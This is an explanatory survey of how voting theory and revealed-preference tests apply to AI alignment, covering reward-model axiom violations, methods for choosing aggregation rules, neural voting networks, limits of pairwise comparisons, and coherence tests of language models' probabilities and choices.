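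Such a reward model therefore violates independence. Suppose that in the earlier example with five raters, z is a slightly worse paraphrase of y. Without z, x would win by three votes to two. With z, the model would rank y above x, so adding a near-copy of y changes the winner. This can easily happen because language models generate many paraphrases of the same answer. Procaccia and colleagues have proposed reducing the weight of replies that have many close neighbours, though someone still has to define how similar two replies must be to count as close.

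An unrestricted reward model at least satisfies unanimity. But a practical reward model has to score replies that were not in its training data, so it must rely on features of the replies. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case. Each reply is represented by a list of numerical features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Each rater's ranking also comes from such a sum. Training chooses the weights that minimise a total loss, which adds a penalty ℓ(r(y) − r(x)) for every rater who prefers x to y.

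Ge and colleagues test these methods against two axioms. Pareto optimality requires the reward model to rank x above y if every rater does. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward model to match the majority's ranking whenever the majority preferences contain no cycles and some weighted sum can reproduce the ranking they form. They prove that training can violate both axioms if the loss function ℓ is either strictly convex or convex and never decreasing, as long as some value of ℓ is below ℓ(0). The Bradley–Terry loss and other common losses meet these conditions. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found a wrong value in the proof but say that correcting it leaves the theorem intact.

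The violation is surprising because every standard voting rule respects unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain it in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* with an example that needs only one rater, who gives the first feature of a reply a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1.

| Reply | Features | Rater's value | Approximate learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
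| b | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| c | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.005 | −0.01 |

Suppose the squares of the learned weights must add up to 1. Training can reduce the loss most by increasing the gap between a and the other two replies, so it puts nearly all the weight on the first feature. As a result, it ranks c below b, although the only rater prefers c. With several raters, disagreement can have the same effect without an explicit limit on the weights. If raters disagree about two replies, a large gap between their rewards incurs a large penalty whichever reply is ranked higher, which keeps the weights small.

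Ge and colleagues first tried penalising the reward model only when it disagrees with a majority. This ensures majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. They prove that no rule for linear rewards can guarantee Pareto optimality if it uses only the direction of each majority. They therefore propose a rule called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. A reply's Copeland score is the number of other replies that it beats by a majority. The rule fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the eligible reply with the highest Copeland score. A reply is eligible only if some set of feature weights produces the ranking so far with that reply added and respects every unanimous preference.

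This rule satisfies both axioms, and a computer can apply it in a reasonable time. If most raters rank a reply first, the rule also ranks it first, and moving the winning reply up in someone's ranking never makes it lose. But the rule assumes that a weighted sum of the features can reproduce every rater's ranking. It also requires the developers to know, or estimate, which preferences are unanimous and which reply in each pair the majority prefers. Ge and colleagues present their results as theoretical and don't claim that the rule produces better language models.

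More flexible reward models don't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy show that training can still violate Pareto optimality when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. They treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters, so a violation means that a reply can be less helpful and more harmful than another and still get a higher reward. Unanimity is more relevant in this setting because a few principles will agree much more often than hundreds of raters.

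Hollender and Kraiczy also find that, for linear rewards and under suitable assumptions, training respects unanimity if the differences between the compared replies are all equally large and point equally often in every direction. Even then, it can violate majority consistency. Real datasets are unlikely to be this even, but developers could make them more even by selecting or reweighting comparisons.

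These theorems show that violations are possible, not how common they are. Nasipuri and colleagues measured violations in a dataset in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. They trained linear reward models on 500 of these groups at a time. The Bradley–Terry model reversed 2.24% of the unanimous preferences and 17.51% of the unanimous and majority preferences combined. Their own method adds a separate correction to each statement's score so that the corrected scores satisfy the axioms, while keeping both the corrections and the errors of the uncorrected scores small. The corrections don't carry over to new statements, so the researchers left them out when they counted violations. The uncorrected scores reversed 0.44% and 1.39% of the same preferences, respectively. The researchers compared both methods with the observed rankings, so the results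 don't show how well either would predict people's views of new statements.

Developers can also stop requiring a single ranking. Halpern and colleagues describe Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a language model directly on pairwise preferences. In the simplest case, with a fixed set of replies, the goal is a maximal lottery. This lottery gives each reply a probability of being chosen, set so that people prefer its choice to that of any other lottery at least as often as the reverse. With the five raters, it always chooses x, which beats both y and z by three votes to two. With Ana, Ben and Caro, it chooses each of the three replies one third of the time.

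## Choosing the requirements for a collective decision

For the five raters in the Borda example, a maximal lottery chooses x and the Borda count chooses y. Each method has attractive properties that the other lacks, and by Arrow's theorem no method has them all, so someone has to decide which to give up. Designers usually decide before they see any votes. They can also make the decision part of the procedure by letting the votes determine the rule, asking people which axioms they accept, or training a neural network on the axioms.

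### Letting the votes pick the rule

In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) define a rule-picking rule as a function that takes a list of candidate rules and a set of rankings, and returns one or more of the candidates. Their rule-picking rule, Aggregation by Consistency, is designed to pick the rule whose result would change least if the rankings were collected again. There is normally only one set of rankings, so the method imitates a repeat by assigning each voter to one of two groups by a coin toss. It then applies each candidate rule to the two groups separately and compares the results. A pair of options adds 1 to the disagreement if the two results rank the pair in opposite orders, and 1/2 if either result ties it. The method picks the candidate with the lowest average disagreement over all possible splits.

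Berker and colleagues take the idea partly from peer review. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two panels judge the same papers. The panels disagreed on more than half of the accepted papers, and many people took this as a sign that the process was arbitrary. Developers who train a language model on the judgments of a few hundred raters have a similar reason to want a result that doesn't depend on which raters they hired.

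Consistency alone isn't enough, since a rule that always ranks the options alphabetically is perfectly consistent. Berker and colleagues therefore consider only rules that treat all voters alike and all options alike. They also count ties as partial disagreement, because otherwise a rule that tied every option would get a perfect score.

The five raters, three with the order x, y, z and two with the order y, z, x, show how the selection works. Suppose the candidates are the Borda count, plurality, which ranks options by how many raters put them first, and veto, which ranks them by how few put them last. There are 32 equally likely ways to split five raters into two groups. In one of them, the first group has two raters who favour x and one who favours y, and the second has one of each. Plurality ranks x above y in the first group and ties them in the second, which adds 1/2. The table gives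 the totals for all 32 splits.

| | Plurality | Borda count | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about x and y | 22 | 25 | 8 |
| Disagreement about x and z | 4 | 10 | 22 |
| Disagreement about y and z | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 34 | 36 | 34 |
| Winner with all five raters | x | y | y |

The method rejects the Borda count and leaves plurality and veto tied, although they have different winners. Berker and colleagues suggest a fixed tie-breaking order for such cases, and here that order would decide the winner. The winner also depends on which voting rules the designers consider, since x would have won if they had left out veto, and y if they had left out plurality.

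Berker and colleagues also use axioms to judge methods for picking a voting rule. Under one axiom, reversal symmetry, if every voter's ranking is reversed, the method should replace each rule it picked with that rule's mirror image, such as plurality with veto. Another axiom concerns votes in which only the first places carry information, because every order of the remaining options is equally common. With enough votes of this kind, the method should pick plurality alone. Aggregation by Consistency satisfies both axioms. Methods that pick whichever rule gives the voters the most total utility all fail the second, because the standard scoring rules all produce the same ranking from such votes, and a method that judges rules only by the rankings they produce can't single out plurality.

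Impossibility theorems also apply to the choice between rules. One condition that seems reasonable is that if a method picks the same rule for each of two electorates, it should also pick that rule when they vote together. Berker and colleagues prove that no rule-picking rule that treats voters alike can guarantee this and also satisfy the two axioms above. Nor can one satisfy reversal symmetry and always preserve monotonicity, the condition that moving an option up in someone's ranking never hurts it. Even if every candidate rule is monotonic, moving an option up can cause the method to switch to a rule that ranks the option lower. Unanimity is preserved, because whichever candidate rule the method picks will respect it for those votes. In tests on simulated and real votes, Aggregation by Consistency rarely violated the conditions it can't guarantee.

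The experiments give some support to consistency as a standard. Berker and colleagues simulated 100 voters who each ranked ten of 100 items, with some error around a true order. For both error models they tried, the rule that a statistician who knew the model would use was the most consistent of those compared and came closest to the true order. This is good evidence for cases with a right answer. But when people disagree because they value different things, a rule could be very consistent simply because it ignores a small minority.

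They also applied the method to 119 proposals for telescope time, each scored by six to eight reviewers. They measured the disagreement between the rankings produced by two halves of the scores, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite ones. Ranking proposals by their average score gave a disagreement of 0.364, compared with 0.371 for the median, 0.409 for the highest score and 0.444 for the lowest. The result for the highest score counts against favouring proposals that have one enthusiastic reviewer.

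Berker and colleagues took their political data from 25 American local elections that used instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places. In 21 of the elections, some rule gave the same ranking for both groups in all ten splits they sampled, but which rule did so varied between elections. In a few elections, instant runoff was the least consistent rule. These comparisons cover the whole ranking of candidates, but an election for one seat only needs a consistent winner. Berker and colleagues note that the method could compare winners instead.

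### Asking people which axioms they accept

In *Axiomatic Choice*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) aim for decisions that as many people as possible accept. Each person reports an axiom, which is a requirement that any decision either obeys or violates, and accepts a decision if it obeys that axiom. A decision consists of the votes, the rule and the outcome. Some axioms concern the rule, such as "use the Borda count". Others concern only the votes and the outcome, such as "the Borda winner must win", which a decision can obey even if a different rule produced the outcome.

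This is easy if everyone's axiom concerns the rule, because the designers can use whichever rule the most people accept. It is also easy if everyone's axiom concerns votes and outcomes. For each possible set of votes, the designers find the outcome that the most people would accept, and these outcomes together make up a rule. Mixing the two kinds of axiom can make the task impossible, as Abramowitz and Mattei show with three agents.

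Their example is abstract, but it fits a company deciding how its AI system should handle a type of request. Ana accepts any outcome that the majority of users wanted. Ben accepts a decision only if the rule is to always answer, and Caro only if the rule is to always refuse.

| Rule | Who accepts if the majority wants an answer | Who accepts if the majority wants a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer | Ana, Ben | Ben |
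| Always refuse | Caro | Ana, Caro |
| Follow the majority | Ana | Ana |

The only other rule, doing the opposite of what the majority wants, satisfies nobody. In each case, some rule leads two people to accept the decision, but no single rule does so in both. To get round this, the company might wait for the votes and then adopt "always answer" or "always refuse", whichever matches the result. But then the system does whatever the majority wants, and Ben and Caro both reject that rule. If the company tells Ben that its rule is to always answer, it misleads him, because it would have refused if the votes had gone the other way. Abramowitz and Mattei call this counterfactual deception. If Ben and Caro know the real rule, only Ana accepts the decisions, so the company would have done better to always answer.

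Rules for picking a voting rule have the same difficulty. When Aggregation by Consistency happens to pick the Borda count, someone who only wants the Borda winner to win can be satisfied, but someone who insists on the Borda count as the rule has no reason to be, since other votes would have led to another rule.

In 2023, Marie Christin Schmidtlein and Ulle Endriss proposed a related procedure, Voting by Axioms, which ranks the axioms by priority and applies the first one that leaves only one possible outcome for the votes at hand. Abramowitz and Mattei construct a case with two axioms about rules, each of which determines the outcome for one of two possible sets of votes, but the rule combining the two outcomes violates both axioms. They prove that this can't happen if all the axioms concern only votes and outcomes.

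Abramowitz and Mattei take the reported axioms at face value, but some people could gain by misreporting theirs. Suppose everyone's axiom concerns the rule. A person who cares only about getting a rule she accepts has no reason to lie, since leaving out an acceptable rule can only make it less likely to win, and adding an unacceptable one can only make it more likely. But most people also prefer some acceptable rules to others. In a made-up case, Ana accepts both plurality and the Borda count, Ben accepts only the Borda count, and Caro accepts only plurality, so each rule has two supporters. If Ana wants x to win and expects the votes of the five raters, she can report that she accepts only plurality, which then wins by two supporters to one. Real voters do seem to think this way. Berker and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred the voting rules that helped their favourite candidate.

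### Training a network to combine votes

A third approach is to train a neural network to choose a winner from rankings and learn its own compromise between the axioms. In *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2024) compare networks trained on examples of a known rule with networks trained directly on the axioms, without examples of correct winners.

The networks that learned from examples copied the winners well but often violated the axioms behind them. One network agreed with plurality in 95.4% of simulated elections. Plurality always satisfies neutrality, the condition that renaming the options changes nothing except the names, but the network satisfied it in only 80.5%. Two of the three types of network also violated anonymity, the same condition for voters. All of them satisfied unanimity, and most satisfied independence at least about as often as the rule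 they had copied. The neutrality test is demanding, because a network fails it if even one of 50 renamings changes the result, but it would still be unfair for a candidate to lose because of her place on the list.

Hornischer and Terzopoulou then tried to teach the networks neutrality by adding copies of the training elections with the options renamed. This worked no better than adding the same number of new elections, but it reduced the number of original elections needed. For two of the network types, a training set with only 10% original elections and 90% renamed copies gave almost the same accuracy.

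To train networks on the axioms themselves, they wrote a penalty for each axiom that grows as the network's output moves away from what the axiom requires. For example, the unanimity penalty adds up the probabilities the network gives to options that everyone ranks below some other option. The most successful network was penalized only for failing to name a winner, violating unanimity, and violating the Condorcet principle, which requires that an option that beats every other by a majority be the only winner. The table gives the percentage of simulated elections in which each rule satisfied each axiom. Stable Voting, a recent rule based on majority comparisons, had the highest average of the 16 established rules they tested.

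| Rule | Anonymity | Neutrality | Condorcet principle | Unanimity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 100 | 100 | 80.2 | 100 | 28.5 |
| Borda count | 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 100 | 37.2 |
| Stable Voting | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 43.0 |
| Standard network, trained on axioms | 77.8 | 75.8 | 92.5 | 100 | 39.5 |
| Network that averages voters, trained on axioms | 100 | 72.5 | 94.2 | 100 | 41.8 |
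| The same, also averaged over renamed options | 100 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | 41.2 |

The final network does better than plurality and the Borda count wherever those rules satisfy an axiom less than 100% of the time, and nearly as well as Stable Voting. Its design, not its training, makes it treat all voters alike and all options alike. It is anonymous because it first averages the voters' rankings, so their order can't matter. It is neutral because it runs every election under all possible renamings of the options, up to 120 of them, and averages the results. The standard network had a penalty for violating anonymity but still violated it in 22.2% of elections. Designers who need one of these two properties without exception should therefore build it in and use training to balance the axioms that can't all hold together.

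The final network is also a new rule. Its set of winners differed from that of each established rule in at least about 9% of elections. In one election with eight voters, it chose option a, which scored 0.51, just above the threshold of 0.5. Option b scored 0.49 and would have won under the Borda count and Stable Voting. The network's output includes no reason for such a choice beyond the scores.

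### What one person wants from a rule

All of these procedures need information about what people want, and developers usually get it by asking people to compare two outputs in a single case. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) argues that such comparisons can miss what someone wants from the rule as a whole. Internal pluralism, as the paper uses the term, means that one person judges rules by several priorities, each of which has authority for her. She might want a rule to save as many people as possible, protect her family, and avoid harming one group more than others.

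Some of these priorities can't be applied to one case at a time. Suppose a rule decides whether household A or household B gets a food parcel on Monday, and which of them gets an equally good one on Thursday. Someone who cares about equality wants each household to get one. If a developer asks her who should get the Monday parcel, her answer depends on who gets the Thursday one, which the developer hasn't told her. She has as much reason to answer A as B, so her concern for equality doesn't affect her answer.

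Suppose this concern has 90% of the weight in her judgement, and helping her relatives, who live in household A, has the other 10%. She will tend to answer A for both parcels, and a system that learns from her answers will conclude that A should get both. By her own standards, sharing the parcels is worth 0.9·1 + 0.1·0.5 = 0.95, while giving both to A is worth 0.9·0 + 0.1·1 = 0.1.

Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority is balanced in this way in every comparison, removing it from the model of the person changes only how noisy her answers are, so no number of such comparisons can reveal how much the priority matters to her. The proof assumes that she gives no special weight to any particular way the rest of the rule might behave. If she assumed that B would get the Thursday parcel, her answer would reflect her concern for equality. A developer could also remove the ambiguity by saying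 where the other parcel goes, or by asking her to compare whole rules.

Other priorities affect the answers, but in a misleading way. Suppose the person wants A to get 55% of the parcels and B 45%, and measures how bad a rule is by the sum of the squared distances between each household's share and its target. One parcel each scores 0.005, both to A scores 0.405, and both to B scores 0.605. Giving a parcel to A rather than B lowers the score by 0.6 if B gets the other parcel, but raises it by only 0.4 if A gets the other parcel. Weighing these two cases, she answers A both times. The developer will find that "always choose A" fits her answers perfectly, though she thinks it is a much worse rule than sharing.

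Coherence requirements are especially easy to miss in this way because they concern how decisions in different cases fit together. One of Flanigan and Si's examples is equal treatment, which requires a rule to decide two cases alike if they differ only in someone's protected group. A person can care a great deal about equal treatment even if her answer to either case alone doesn't show it.

A comparison may also have no decisive answer. Flanigan and Si add up the reasons for each option separately. If the reasons for both are weak, the person is indifferent, as when a runaway trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag. If the reasons for both are strong and neither side clearly outweighs the other, she is in conflict, as when it will hit either her mother or a thousand strangers. Conflict resembles a preferential gap, since adding one more stranger probably wouldn't resolve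 it. A developer who insists on an answer records a preference in both situations.

Such indecision seems to be common. Flanigan and Si examined 20 interviews from an earlier study, in which people talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen of the 20 showed signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard, and eight did so in at least two of the three choices. In simulations, letting people say they were undecided meant that considerably fewer questions were needed to learn their priorities accurately. Flanigan and Si propose asking people directly for their priorities and using the answers to interpret their comparisons.

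### Chosen and imposed rules compared

An imposed rule is more predictable. If a company announces that it will use plurality, anyone with the rankings can work out the result. With Aggregation by Consistency, nobody knows which rule will apply until the votes are in. In practice, the method also tests only a random sample of the ways to split the votes, so two runs on the same votes can pick different rules when the candidate rules are about equally consistent. With a trained network, the only way to predict the result is to run it.

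A chosen rule can fit the case better. No single rule was the most consistent in all 25 elections, so any rule the authorities imposed would have been less consistent than another in some of them. How much this matters depends on how much the people affected care about consistency. If they care more about equality or protecting a minority, the designers need a different standard for choosing the rule, and they may not learn this from comparisons of single cases.

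Choosing the rule from the votes also creates a new way to manipulate the result. Suppose the company breaks ties in favour of plurality, so that x wins with the five raters. One of the two who favour y can pretend to rank z last instead of x. This doesn't change anyone's first choice, so plurality's total disagreement stays at 34. But four of the five raters now rank z last, which makes veto much more consistent, and its total falls from 34 to 25. The Borda count's total falls only to 33. The method therefore picks veto, and y wins. If the company had imposed either plurality or veto, the same lie would not have changed the winner.

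Imposed rules aren't safe from manipulation either. Hornischer and Terzopoulou cite work by Wesley Holliday and colleagues in which large enough networks learned to gain from misreporting under every voting rule tested, though some rules were harder to manipulate than others. Whoever imposes a rule also gains an advantage. Berker and colleagues point out that an official running for re-election could change the voting rule to suit herself, and that agreeing in advance on how to choose the rule would make this harder. She could still try to influence which rules are on the list to choose from.

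Designers can get some of the benefits of both by running the selection on past votes and then fixing the winning rule for future ones. Everyone then knows the rule before voting, and a rater can't change it by misreporting in the current decision. The rule will fit less well if opinions change, and voters who adapt to it may produce rankings quite unlike those used to select it. If people know the company will repeat the selection every year, they also have a reason to misreport now to get a better rule later.

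## Testing whether a system meets a requirement

A designer who has fixed a requirement needs to know whether the system meets it, and one who has left it to training needs to know how close the system has come to meeting it. Neither can check the standard axioms directly, because the axioms cover every pair of lotteries and a tester can ask only a finite number of questions. For some axioms, such as continuity, no finite set of answers could show a violation. Suppose the traveller prefers Bangkok to a 74% chance of Cardiff, but prefers a 76% chance of Cardiff to Bangkok. Continuity requires only that some probability makes her indifferent, and the tester may not have tried the right one.

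*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) avoids this problem by using representation theorems that apply to finite sets of answers. Economists developed several of these theorems to infer people's preferences from their purchases. Andrews applies them to language models and suggests using the resulting measures as training penalties.

### Why these tests are exhaustive

According to each theorem, a set of answers satisfies certain axioms if and only if some objective could have produced those answers. The objective might be a probability assignment, a utility function or both. If the answers satisfy the axioms, no further test of the same answers can show that they are incoherent by that standard.

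A list of common-sense checks doesn't give this guarantee. Suppose a system assigns a probability of 0.7 to rain tomorrow, 0.7 to wind and 0.3 to both. A tester might check that each number lies between 0 and 1, and that the probability of both is no higher than the probability of rain or the probability of wind. The answers pass both checks but are incoherent. The probabilities of rain and wind add to 1.4, and the probability of at least one can't exceed 1, so the probability of both must be at least 0.4. A test derived from the representation theorem for probabilities always catches a case like this.

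These tests also need no labelled data, meaning questions paired with their right answers. The tester only has to know how the events are logically related, which she does because she wrote the questions. She doesn't have to know whether it rained, or ask people which answer they prefer, so a program can generate as many problems as she wants. A forecaster can be perfectly coherent but badly calibrated, and testing calibration means waiting to see whether events with a stated probability of 0.7 happen about 70% of the time.

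The guarantee covers only the answers the tester has collected. A system that passes on fifty questions may contradict itself on the next one.

### Measuring incoherent probabilities

Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that an agent's probabilities for a finite list of events fit some coherent probability assignment if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them, meaning a set of bets that guarantees the agent a loss. Andrews uses this result to measure how incoherent the probabilities are, by calculating how much profit a bettor could guarantee for each unit staked.

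Let pᵢ be the probability that the system gives to event i. The bettor chooses a stake bᵢ, which is positive if she bets on the event and negative if she bets against it. She receives bᵢ(1 − pᵢ) if the event happens and −bᵢpᵢ if it doesn't. Let Πⱼ(b) be her total profit in case j, where the cases are all the ways in which the events could turn out together. The measure is:

L = the maximum over b of the minimum over j of Πⱼ(b), subject to |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1.

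The bettor picks the stakes that make her worst case as good as possible. Her total stake is limited, because otherwise she could double a guaranteed profit by doubling every bet. Finding the best stakes is a linear program, a problem whose objective and constraints involve only sums of the unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers, and standard software can solve it efficiently. L is 0 exactly when the probabilities are coherent.

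Suppose a system assigns 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to no rain. The two numbers can't both be right, since they add up to 1.1. A bettor stakes half a unit against each event.

| Weather | Profit on the bet against rain | Profit on the bet against no rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | −0.5·0.4 = −0.20 | 0.5·0.5 = 0.25 | 0.05 |
| No rain | 0.5·0.6 = 0.30 | −0.5·0.5 = −0.25 | 0.05 |

She makes 0.05 whatever the weather, and no other stakes guarantee more. If the true probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45, each of the system's numbers would be wrong by 0.05, so no bet could have an expected profit above 0.05 per unit staked. A bet's guaranteed profit can't be larger than its expected profit.

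By the same reasoning, L is also the smallest number for which the stated probabilities can be made coherent by changing each by at most L. In the example of rain and wind, the answers become coherent if the probabilities of rain and wind each fall from 0.7 to 0.667 and the probability of both rises from 0.3 to 0.333, so L is about 0.033.

The program gets harder to solve as the number of possible cases grows. Twenty logically independent events can turn out in more than a million ways. Andrews's procedure keeps the number of cases manageable by starting from a list of them, such as rain in Boston but not in New York, and building the events out of them.

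### Testing choices from budgets

Testing preferences requires a different theorem, which the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967. The tester gives the system a budget and a set of prices, lets it choose how much of each good to buy, and repeats this with other prices. Suppose the system buys apples and pears on two days.

| Day | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Bundle bought | Cost | Cost of the other day's bundle |
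|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 1 apple, 2 pears | $5 | $4 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 2 apples, 1 pear | $5 | $4 |

On Monday the system could have bought Tuesday's bundle and had a dollar left to buy more fruit. If it always prefers more fruit to less, it must strictly prefer Monday's bundle. But on Tuesday it could have bought Monday's bundle and had a dollar left, so it must also strictly prefer Tuesday's. No utility function can give each bundle a higher number than the other.

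The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP, rules out such contradictions. Bundle t is directly revealed preferred to bundle s if the system could have afforded s when it bought t. In symbols, this is pₜ·xₛ ≤ pₜ·xₜ, where pₜ·xₛ is the cost of s at the prices of purchase t. Chains of these comparisons also count, so if t is revealed preferred to s and s to r, then t is revealed preferred to r. GARP requires that if t is revealed preferred to s, then t didn't cost less than s when the system bought s.

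The chains matter because a set of purchases can be incoherent even if no two of them conflict. Suppose a system has $2 to spend on each of three days.

| Day | Apple | Pear | Plum | Bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $2 | $1 | $3 | 1 apple |
| Tuesday | $3 | $2 | $1 | 1 pear |
| Wednesday | $1 | $3 | $2 | 1 plum |

Monday's choice reveals that the system prefers an apple to a pear, Tuesday's that it prefers a pear to a plum, and Wednesday's that it prefers a plum to an apple. Any two of these choices are consistent, because they don't reveal opposite preferences between the same two fruits. All three together form a cycle like the coffee drinker's.

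Afriat's theorem states that purchases satisfy GARP if and only if some utility function explains all of them. If any function that always favours having more of something explains them, then a continuous and concave one does too. A concave function never shows increasing returns from moving in a fixed direction, so the tester can assume diminishing returns without excluding any behaviour she would otherwise accept.

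GARP either holds or fails, but a tester may want to know how badly it fails. Afriat's critical cost efficiency index measures this by ignoring comparisons that are too close. For a number e between 0 and 1, the tester treats bundle s as affordable at purchase t only if it would have cost no more than e times what the system spent. The index is the upper limit of the values of e at which the purchases pass GARP. In the two-day example, the other bundle cost $4 out of $5, so the index is 4/5 = 0.8. In the three-day example it is 1/2, because each cheaper fruit cost half the budget. People commonly read an index of 0.8 as meaning that the system wasted 20% of its money, but Andrews notes that Echenique (2021) raises objections to the usual interpretations.

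The index also has a technical flaw. Suppose apples and pears both cost $1 on Monday, and the system buys three apples and one pear. On Tuesday, when an apple costs $1 and a pear $2, it buys one apple and three pears for $7, although Monday's bundle would have cost only $5. On Monday, both bundles cost $4. These purchases violate GARP, but Monday's comparison no longer counts once e is even slightly below 1. The index is therefore 1, the same as for purchases that satisfy GARP.

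Andrews proves that such exact ties have probability zero under four conditions. The tester must draw the prices independently from continuous distributions, and draw any varying incomes independently of the prices. The system must spend its whole budget, and each choice must depend only on that question's prices and income. Asking each question in a new conversation helps meet the last condition. Rounding prices to whole dollars would make ties possible again. Other indices measure how much money a trader could extract from the system. They are positive exactly when GARP fails, but a tiny change in what the system buys can make them jump.

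### Testing beliefs and preferences together

A system could have coherent probabilities and coherent tastes, yet ignore its probabilities when it decides. Echenique and Saito (2015) proved a theorem that lets us test both together. In the test, the system divides a budget between claims that each pay $1 in one state of the world and nothing in the others.

| Budget | Price of a rain claim | Price of a dry claim | Rain claims bought | Dry claims bought |
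|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0.60 | $0.40 | 11 | 8.5 |
| $100 | $0.50 | $0.50 | 90 | 110 |

With $10, the system arranges to have more money if it rains than if it stays dry, even though claims that pay if it rains cost more. If the system doesn't like risk for its own sake, this makes sense only if it thinks the probability of rain is at least 60%. With $100, the system arranges to have more money if it stays dry, which makes sense only if it thinks the probability of rain is at most 50%. No single belief fits both choices, but they still pass GARP because the system couldn't have afforded the larger bundle when it had $10.

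The general condition compares payoffs in pairs, with the larger payoff first. The tester looks for a list of pairs in which each state and each purchase appears as often on the larger side as on the smaller side. In each pair, she divides the price of the claim with the larger payoff by the price of the other claim. She then multiplies these ratios together, and the system fails if the product exceeds 1. Here the pairs are 11 > 8.5 and 110 > 90, and the product is (0.60/0.40)·(0.50/0.50) = 1.5, so the system fails.

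Echenique and Saito prove that choices meet this condition exactly when one probability assignment and one concave utility function for money explain them all. Andrews adds an index that ignores close comparisons between payoffs, just as the cost-efficiency index ignores close comparisons between costs. Andrews's index is 90/110, or about 0.82, in this example, and equals 1 only if the choices satisfy the condition.

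Failing this test is less damning than failing the others, because a system could fail it for sensible reasons, such as valuing money more when it rains or avoiding bets with unknown odds. Andrews points to theorems that allow for such behaviour, though their weaker axioms also rule out less. He found no published results of the joint test on a language model, but he cites Yamin and colleagues (2026), who found that the probabilities models stated didn't fully explain the decisions they made.

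### How much a pass means

A system can pass because the questions gave it little chance to fail. Suppose it has $5 on each of the two days in the first apple and pear example, and picks a random point on each day's budget line. It violates GARP only if Monday's bundle falls in the third of the line that it could also have afforded on Tuesday, and Tuesday's bundle falls in the third that it could also have afforded on Monday. It therefore passes eight times out of nine without having any preferences. If the prices had been the same on both days and only the budget had changed, it could never have failed. A high score means little unless the tester also reports how often random choices would pass.

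An early study of GPT-3.5 shows why this matters. In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave the model budgets to divide in four domains: risk, time, food and sharing with others. Its average cost-efficiency index was above 0.997 in all four, higher than human subjects scored in comparable experiments. But every task involved only two goods, and the study used relatively few budgets. Andrews accepts that the study had enough power for its own purposes, but thinks richer problems would expose more violations. The study is now mainly of historical interest because the model is several generations old.

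Answers can also change with the wording. Andrews would have the tester describe the same problem in several ways, or reorder the options, and count any inconsistency as a violation. This seems fair when the descriptions mean the same thing, since the system's user would not expect a paraphrase to change her investments.

Roles make consistency harder to test, because a model playing a cautious pensioner ought to choose differently from one playing a professional gambler. Andrews therefore recommends testing within one role at a time. He also cites a 2025 study by Wen in which giving a model a specialised role, such as biotechnology expert or economist, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP, so a model that passes in one role may fail in another.

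*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) similarly finds that the results of such tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the domain. It also notes that the classical theory assumes a single agent with an explicit budget. Researchers testing a language model have to decide what in the prompt counts as the budget and what in the reply counts as the purchase.

Random sampling adds another complication. A language model computes a score for each token, a word or piece of a word that it could produce next. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, treat these scores as utilities. If the model has to answer A or B, and the scores are u(A) and u(B), then:

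P(A)/P(B) = e^((u(A) − u(B))/τ).

Here τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. If A scores 1 higher than B, the model chooses A 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and always as the temperature approaches 0. At high temperatures, a model can therefore produce an occasional cycle even if its scores rank the options consistently. At a temperature of 0, the answers don't show which choices were close.

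### What tests of language models have found

*Sparks of Rationality* tests each of the four standard axioms with a separate set of questions. For completeness, the researchers presented each pair of options in both orders and counted a violation if the model couldn't decide or changed its answer. For transitivity, they asked the model to compare every pair in a group of three options, such as telling a lie that saves a life, telling the truth so that someone dies, and staying silent so that someone dies. For continuity, they offered a choice between a certain $20 and a gamble that paid either $30 or $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 points. A coherent model should switch to the gamble once and never switch back. For independence, they checked whether mixing the same third lottery into both options reversed the model's choice.

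In every model family tested, models that reasoned before answering complied more often than models that didn't. The researchers also tried to make models act as if they were angry, joyful, sad or afraid, by instructing them or by altering their internal activity. Both methods modestly reduced compliance, and stronger emotions reduced it more.

But some of the questions are easy. In the paper's printed independence example, the model chooses between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The first option is at least as good whatever happens, whereas Allais's example gives people a reason to hesitate. The prompts for continuity and independence also include an instruction to maximise monetary gain. They are a useful test of whether the model can follow that instruction consistently, but they don't show what it would prefer without the instruction.

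Buchanan and Foster studied a narrower kind of choice, between investments that differed in expected return and risk. They gave twelve models menus of these investments and made them answer with a single token. They read the scores directly from models with public weights and estimated them from repeated answers for the others. The models almost always preferred higher returns and lower risk, ranked investments transitively, and responded smoothly to gradual changes. All were risk averse, but to different degrees, so different models can choose quite different portfolios from the same menu.

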